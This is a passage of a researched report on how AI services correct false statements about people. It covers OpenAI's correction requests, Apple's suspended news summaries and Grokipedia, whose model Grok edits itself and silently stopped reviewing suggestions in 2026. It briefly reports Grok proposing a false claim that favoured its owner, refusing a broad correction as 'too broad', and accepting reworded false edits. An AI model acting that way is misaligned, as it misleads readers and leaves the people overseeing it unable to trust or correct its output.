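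OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lets people ask OpenAI to correct or remove false statements about themselves. OpenAI promises to consider these requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". A newspaper could hardly make its correction of Calloway's article depend on the capabilities of its printing press.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for proof of identity, reasons and links to the chats in question, but those chats may belong to other people. She would also need to provide the evidence herself, because OpenAI does not independently investigate disputed facts. A court record naming the person actually convicted should help, because OpenAI gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. If OpenAI agrees, it will keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers, but she will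 have to contact the news site and search engines separately.

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. The company completed 75,560 of them at least in part and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. This looks far better than noyb's experience, but the figures do not separate requests to correct false answers from requests to correct account details, such as a misspelt name. Many were probably about accounts, since OpenAI gives failure to verify an account as a reason for refusing requests. Reporting the two kinds separately would be easy and much more informative.

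### Apple's news summaries

A company can also withdraw the whole feature. In late 2024, Apple's AI was summarizing news alerts on iPhones, and some of the summaries were false. One said, under the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. According to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025), others said that Luke Littler had won a darts final before he played it and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

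The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Critics said a label was not enough, and Apple then suspended the summaries for news apps. The suspension immediately stopped both the inaccurate summaries and the accurate ones, which anyone with an iPhone could confirm.

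Apple brought the feature back that summer in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose whether to turn it on for news, and that the summaries appeared in italics with a label. According to AppleInsider, a warning in red read "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information". Apple said it had improved the summaries, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that they returned in the full release of iOS 26.

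Apple does not appear to have sent a correction to people who received the false alerts. It may not have known who they were, because each iPhone generates its own summaries. The BBC could have alerted everyone who used its app, but most of them had never seen the error, and the BBC had not made the error.

### What gets reported after an AI failure

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* looks at responses to AI failures of all kinds. Its researchers used a language model to extract the responses from 9,705 entries in three incident databases, using one media article for each, and could classify 6,893 of the entries. They started with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks. Because it did not cover much of what they found, they added four categories: correcting or restricting a system, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

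Between 77 and 81 per cent of the classified entries in each database included at least one response from the new categories, so news stories about a failure often describe a restriction, a lawsuit, a payment or a denial. The percentages do not measure how often companies correct a false statement, because the categories also cover actions by courts and other outsiders. Journalists are also more likely to write about a lawsuit than an unannounced repair, and the researchers did not check whether companies did what they announced.

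The study treats denial as harmful, not just as a weak form of repair, because a company that denies a problem can delay the feedback that regulators and courts need, and people may remain exposed to the problem for longer. A complaints address that nobody answers can have the same effect. Apple's critics could keep up the pressure because they had screenshots of the alerts, but outsiders seldom have screenshots of private chats.

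### Could a service notify the people it misled?

Many services already have much of what they need to notify people who saw an error. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations, each linked to an account, until the user deletes them. If Calloway's complaint were about ChatGPT, the company could search for her name and use software to find the answers stating that she had a conviction. After a person checked the results, the company could put a notice in each of those chats: "An earlier answer here said that Ruth Calloway has a conviction for fraud. She does not."

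The search would miss people who had deleted the chat or used the service without an account. It would also go through private conversations, which some users would dislike even if only software read most of them. The company could limit the intrusion by searching only for the disputed claim, and only after confirming that it was false. Keeping a separate index of the people named in answers would make searches faster but would create a sensitive record of who had asked about whom.

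None of the large AI companies appears to notify users of factual errors this way. Social networks have done something similar. X alerts people who liked, reposted or replied to a post if it later receives a Community Note. In 2020, Facebook began showing messages to people who had interacted with harmful false claims about COVID-19 that it had since removed. These networks were correcting other people's posts, which may be less embarrassing than admitting their own mistakes.

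EU law may already require some notices. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The law's definition of "recipient" is broad and could include a person who asked a chatbot about Calloway. No regulator seems to have applied the rule to chatbot answers, and a company would probably argue that the effort was disproportionate. That argument would be weaker if the company had saved the chats and could send the notices automatically.

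Notices for every error would soon become a nuisance. If the imaginary assistant with 200,000 wrong answers a day had 2 million daily users, each would get a wrong answer about once every ten days. News Co/Lab's distinction between serious and minor corrections would help. A false report of a conviction or a wrong medicine dose deserves a notice, while the wrong year for a film usually does not. Speed matters too, since a voter given the wrong polling date needs the correction before the election.

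### Repairing every future answer

When the local site corrects its report about Calloway, copies of the original may remain on other websites and in people's cuttings. An assistant has an advantage over a newspaper here, because the company that repairs it can change the answer for everyone who asks from then on, in every language, without having to find old copies. If many people are going to ask about her, the repair could prevent more false beliefs than a notice that few readers see.

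But someone who has read about the conviction has no reason to ask again, and may vote against Calloway or tell a neighbour. If the company corrects the answer without announcing it, she has nothing to show that neighbour. Outsiders also cannot count the company's mistakes or tell whether it keeps making the same kind.

A public correction can reach more people than the error did, a problem newspapers seldom face. If only 120 people received the false answer, a notice naming Calloway on the company's website could introduce the accusation to thousands more. The company could instead give her a signed letter and publish an entry without her name: "3 December: we corrected answers that wrongly gave a local councillor a fraud conviction. The cause was an error on a news site. We found 120 such answers and notified 90 users."

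## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia that its own model edits

A single model, Grok, writes Grokipedia's articles, decides which changes to accept and makes the corrections. Anyone can read the articles, whereas outsiders rarely see the mistakes in a model's private answers. For the first few months, the site also showed Grok's decisions as they happened, so researchers could study how a model does an editor's work and what happens when it stops doing that work.

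xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased towards the left. Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles the next day, compared with over 7 million in the English Wikipedia. Musk promised that his encyclopedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", in a post quoted by Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

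By mid-January 2026, Grokipedia had more than 5.6 million articles and had been adding roughly 60,000 a day. If a person had spent an hour checking each new article, xAI would have needed about 7,500 reviewers working eight hours a day.

### How Grok decides on a change

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia's articles directly, but a logged-in reader can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion. A public log for each article shows the suggestion as "in review", then as "approved" or "rejected". An approved suggestion is marked "implemented" once the text has changed. Grok also suggests changes of its own, which it then accepts or rejects.

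The Tow Center collected these decisions from a live feed on the site. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok was by then making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from people. Accounts differ on when Grok's suggestions overtook people's. CJR describes a spike in December 2025, while *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) puts the change around January 2026, citing the same Tow Center data.

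The similar acceptance rates are weak evidence that Grok does not favour its own work, because its suggestions may have been better or worse than people's, and models that judge their own text tend to make the same mistakes they made when writing it. Some of its refusals look sensible, including one that many Wikipedia editors would have agreed with. After the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez declined an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding this to her entry, then rejected its own proposal because it would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance".

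Other suggestions were false. On 31 January 2026, a day after the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. Searching the files for his name would have turned up several mentions. According to CJR, Grok's suggestions seemed to draw on trending topics and daily news on X.

Grok took a median of about three minutes to decide on a suggested edit, according to the Tow Center figures that DiResta and Robertson cite. That is far quicker than the approval queue on the Russian Wikipedia. Someone who found a wrong date in her own biography would have had good reason to prefer Grokipedia's system, at least while it was working.

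### What people could correct

Grok approved 76.5 per cent of suggestions labelled as factual updates in the sample that DiResta and Robertson later collected. This figure does not measure how often it was right. The Tow Center's logs contained genuine corrections, but also spam, vandalism and attempts to give an entry a political slant.

In *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, The Verge's Robert Hart describes how Grok rejected a suggestion and then accepted a similar one worded differently. A human editor might also accept a suggestion after hearing a clearer explanation. But if wording matters this much, a persistent contributor can keep rephrasing a false claim until Grok accepts it. On Wikipedia, other volunteers would probably notice the repeated attempts and could ask an administrator to block the account.

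Grokipedia's correction form suits small mistakes, such as a wrong year in a highlighted sentence, better than problems that affect a whole article. In November 2025 a user asked Grok to fix some duplicated articles, and it refused the request as "too broad". A year later Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two entries about himself, one of which had merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Correcting this would require separating the two men's biographies and deleting a page, which is hard to request one passage at a time.

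Renée DiResta had a similar reason to care whether corrections worked, because her own entry repeated a conspiracy theory that her former research team at Stanford University had censored 22 million tweets. She therefore has a personal interest in the site's failings, but her main findings about the halt come from public pages that others could check.

Thirteen people made 42.6 per cent of all human suggestions, about 3,000 each, while over half of contributors made only one. The busiest submitted more than 8,000 across 4,000 pages. Grokipedia's contributors do not seem to be the same people as Wikipedia's volunteers. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the kinds of contributors that the same topics attracted on the two sites and found only a weak correlation (0.18, where 1 would mean that the topics ranked in the same order). Its Grokipedia data cover a short period soon after the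 site opened to suggestions, so the pattern may have changed.

### The halt in April 2026

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Ronald Robertson, a researcher at Stanford, noticed that some suggested edits had been pending for more than six weeks. They wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they tried an uncontroversial edit. The entry on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, did not mention that it had first sold shares to the public in June, and they suggested adding this. Other people had already suggested it, some the day after the sale, and were still waiting.

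DiResta and Robertson then looked for any page that was still changing. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its pages, but its search box lists the most-viewed titles containing whatever word a reader types. They entered the 10,000 most common words in the site's titles, which gave them over 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggested edits. Grok had not accepted or rejected any of them in the previous three months.

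Grok approved 12 suggestions for the ChatGPT entry on 24 April, the day they were submitted, but had not approved or rejected any submitted since. The researchers found the same pattern on the largest political entries and on the page of a second-division football club, so the subject did not seem to matter.

Grok might still have been revising articles without the edits appearing in the log. To test this, the researchers compared copies of about 480 pages that the Wayback Machine had saved both before and after 24 April. The text had not changed on any of them. If even 1 per cent of Grokipedia's pages had changed, a random sample of that size would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. These pages are not a random sample, but they probably favour prominent topics, which an encyclopedia would be most likely to update.

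| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 January | The live feed of edits is still working |
| 5 March | The feed's address returns an error |
| 14 March | A mass rewrite changes articles across the site |
| March to mid-April | Grok stops making suggestions, in stages |
| About 24 April | Grok stops ruling on people's suggestions |
| 5 August | DiResta and Robertson report the halt |
| Late September | Updates resume |

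DiResta and Robertson reject the idea that spam had overwhelmed the system, because 97 per cent of suggestions were labelled as factual updates. The label is weak evidence, since somebody trying to insert a false claim could use it too. A better argument against the spam explanation is that Grok had been approving suggestions up to the day it stopped.

By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, but people had submitted only about 3,200 since April, an average of 216 a week. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog must have built up before the halt, when Grok left some suggestions undecided even while it decided others within minutes.

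xAI did not announce that it had stopped reviewing suggestions, and the form stayed open. One frequent contributor wrote on X that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but could not tell him when reviews would resume. When Wikipedia's ClueBot NG broke down in 2011, volunteers could still undo bad edits themselves. Grokipedia's readers could only fill in a form that nobody was processing.

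### A log that changed its past decisions

DiResta and Robertson compared the Tow Center's saved records with the live site and found that many suggestions once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected. The cause seems to have been the rewrite of 14 March. Each suggestion was tied to the passage that the reader had highlighted. When the rewrite changed that passage, the software could no longer find it and marked the suggestion as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found".

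Grok approved ten early suggestions for the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine later appeared in the log as rejected, although the article still seemed to include the changes. A contributor checking the log would think Grok had refused her correction, and an auditor counting the decisions would underestimate how often Grok approved suggestions.

This was probably an accident, and any publisher could make a similar programming mistake, but it is easy to prevent. If the site had saved each decision with its date and the text at that time, and added later events as new entries, the rewrite could not have changed the earlier record. Researchers noticed the fault only because the Tow Center had made its own copy while the live feed was still available.

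### What resumed in September

Grokipedia began updating again in late September 2026 and released version 0.3, with a redesigned homepage, on the 30th. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish technology report, says that Grok had started rechecking some entries and processing readers' suggestions again. Nobody appears to have published how many of the 13,002 suggestions Grok has since decided, so it is unclear whether the backlog is gone.

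Grokipedia updated prominent pages first. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed that it now recorded several deaths that had occurred since April, and that it no longer described Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister, as Mayor of Greater Manchester. Lesser-known pages still had many errors. Adair also found the articles "often out of date" in November, about a month after the restart. Starting with popular pages makes sense for a site with more than 6 million pages, most of which hardly anyone reads. But someone whose little-read biography is false may get little help from readers in correcting it.

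### Content and sources compared with Wikipedia

Much of Grokipedia began as Wikipedia text. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two sites shortly after the launch and found that 56 per cent of the Grokipedia articles it collected carried Wikipedia's open licence. On average, these were 90 per cent similar to the originals. Musk said the copying was intentional, because his team had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. The proportion may have fallen since then, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) observes that later versions appear to depend less directly on Wikipedia's text.

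Tuquero found that Grokipedia passages departing from Wikipedia often had no source or were misleading. Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's except for one added line, which said that her father had died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017.

*What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite twice as many sources, but that a smaller share of those sources are reliable. Grokipedia uses more academic and government sources and more material written by internet users, while Wikipedia relies more on news websites. Articles that Grokipedia had not taken from Wikipedia were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's versions to cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite one on their blacklist.

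The blacklist figure exaggerates the difference, because Wikipedia's software blocks links to blacklisted sites. The other comparison also uses Wikipedia's standards, which Musk rejects, but the study found the same overall pattern with separate reliability scores for websites. The extra length of Grokipedia's articles doesn't fully explain the result. If Grokipedia's sources were individually as good as Wikipedia's, citing twice as many would at most double an article's chance of including an unreliable one.

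Citations of the worst sources were rare. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counted 34 citations of InfoWars, a conspiracy website, across the entire encyclopedia. One was in an article about the false theory that Bill and Hillary Clinton have had people killed. Another count found 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. A historian might reasonably cite either site to show what its writers believe, but not as evidence for their claims.

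In May 2026, Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri published a comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a considerable number diverged, and the news outlets cited in the diverging articles leaned further to the right. Among the most heavily edited pairs of articles, Grokipedia's versions were much longer and had fewer references for their length, though they could still have had more references in total.

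A difference in political slant does not show which encyclopedia is more accurate or fair. Wikipedia has its own biases, but its volunteers settle disputes over wording and sources in public, a process that DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* calls slow and sometimes messy. Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that Wikipedia makes bias "visible and contestable", and that Grokipedia replaces this process with automated authorship that outsiders cannot examine.

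### What Grokipedia adds

Grokipedia contains useful material that Wikipedia lacks. Adair thought its articles were terribly written and far too long, but wrote that they often added content and context missing from Wikipedia. He welcomed the criticisms and controversies section in his own entry. DiResta and Robertson found many articles thorough and well organised. The New York Sun's *Grokipedia Is Misunderstood* argues that Grok can find information that most people have forgotten.

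A model is also well suited to dull updates. Volunteers tend to work on subjects that interest them, which are not always the ones people read about. Software could check every small town's population against a new census the day it was published. Grokipedia's five-month halt is more damaging because keeping pages current should have been one of its main advantages.

Grokipedia's audience is hard to measure. The web traffic company Similarweb estimated that the site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Grokipedia's data show over 83 million views of Barack Obama's entry since the launch, which looks too high for a site of that size unless programs made many of the visits. Its errors can also spread through other services. DiResta and Robertson mention an analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from AI assistants, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia.

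### Faults of the model and choices by the owner

The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok*, from a blog about Wikipedia, separates four choices behind Grokipedia: who writes the articles, who governs the site, whether it aims at a particular outcome, and which sources it trusts. Blaming everything wrong with Grokipedia on automation or on Musk would miss these distinctions. The choices reinforce one another, but another publisher could combine them differently, for example by having a model write the articles and letting an elected board of volunteers set the rules.

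Some of the errors are typical of language models. Grok reported the death of Feist's father but cited a source that could not have reported it, and it mixed up two men named Bill Adair. In *Grokipedia*, an early review of the site, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several inaccuracies to bad sources that Grok had failed to question, particularly when sources disagreed. He suggested that the software list the points it was unsure about and ask people who know the subject about them. That would keep most of the speed of automation and use human attention where it is likely to help, but it would miss errors the model was confident about.

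404 Media also found that some pages contained phrases such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", apparently left over from Grok's working notes. Any reader would have caught these, but xAI chose to publish the articles without having anyone read them.

That phrase also suggests that Grok had instructions not to cite Wikipedia. If so, xAI could control which websites Grok used and could presumably have instructed it not to rely on InfoWars. Letting it use InfoWars would then be an editorial decision by the company, even if no employee ever saw the article on the Clintons.

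The political slant is harder to explain. At launch, Grokipedia's entry on Musk left out a gesture he had made in January 2025 that many people saw as a Nazi salute, although Wikipedia's article mentioned it. xAI might have instructed Grok to treat him favourably, or the bias might have come from Grok's training or from posts on X. CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had previously intervened to change Grok's answers in particular cases. The New York Sun says that xAI's engineers had added instructions reflecting his politics. These reports make deliberate influence more plausible but do not show what caused the omission.

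xAI could settle much of this by publishing Grokipedia's instructions and a list of the sources it favours or excludes. Researchers could then give the same instructions to another model, or take out the political ones, and see which differences remained. As things stand, they can measure the slant of the articles but can only guess where it came from. The company has shown little interest in explaining. Several news organisations that asked it about Grokipedia received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

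xAI's responsibility for the halt is clearer. DiResta and Robertson did not know whether the company was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the site. Perhaps the software broke or became too expensive to run. But the company could have closed the form, put a notice on each page giving the date of the last update, or assigned a few employees to urgent complaints. A language model does not prevent its owner from doing any of these things.

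A site run with more care might therefore do much better with a similar model, but Grokipedia cannot show how much better, or whether newer models would still merge two people's biographies. No comparable site with human editors, published instructions and a permanent log has yet operated on this scale, so Grokipedia's error rate is a poor guide to what AI-edited encyclopedias in general can achieve.

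Grokipedia depends on one company, which could be a problem for any similar site, however good its model. If the Wikimedia Foundation closed Wikipedia, anyone could copy the articles and their histories and keep editing them. The company behind Grokipedia wrote a more restrictive licence for the site's original articles, and much of the system that maintains them is private. During the halt, Grokipedia's 13 busiest contributors could not correct the sentences they had written.
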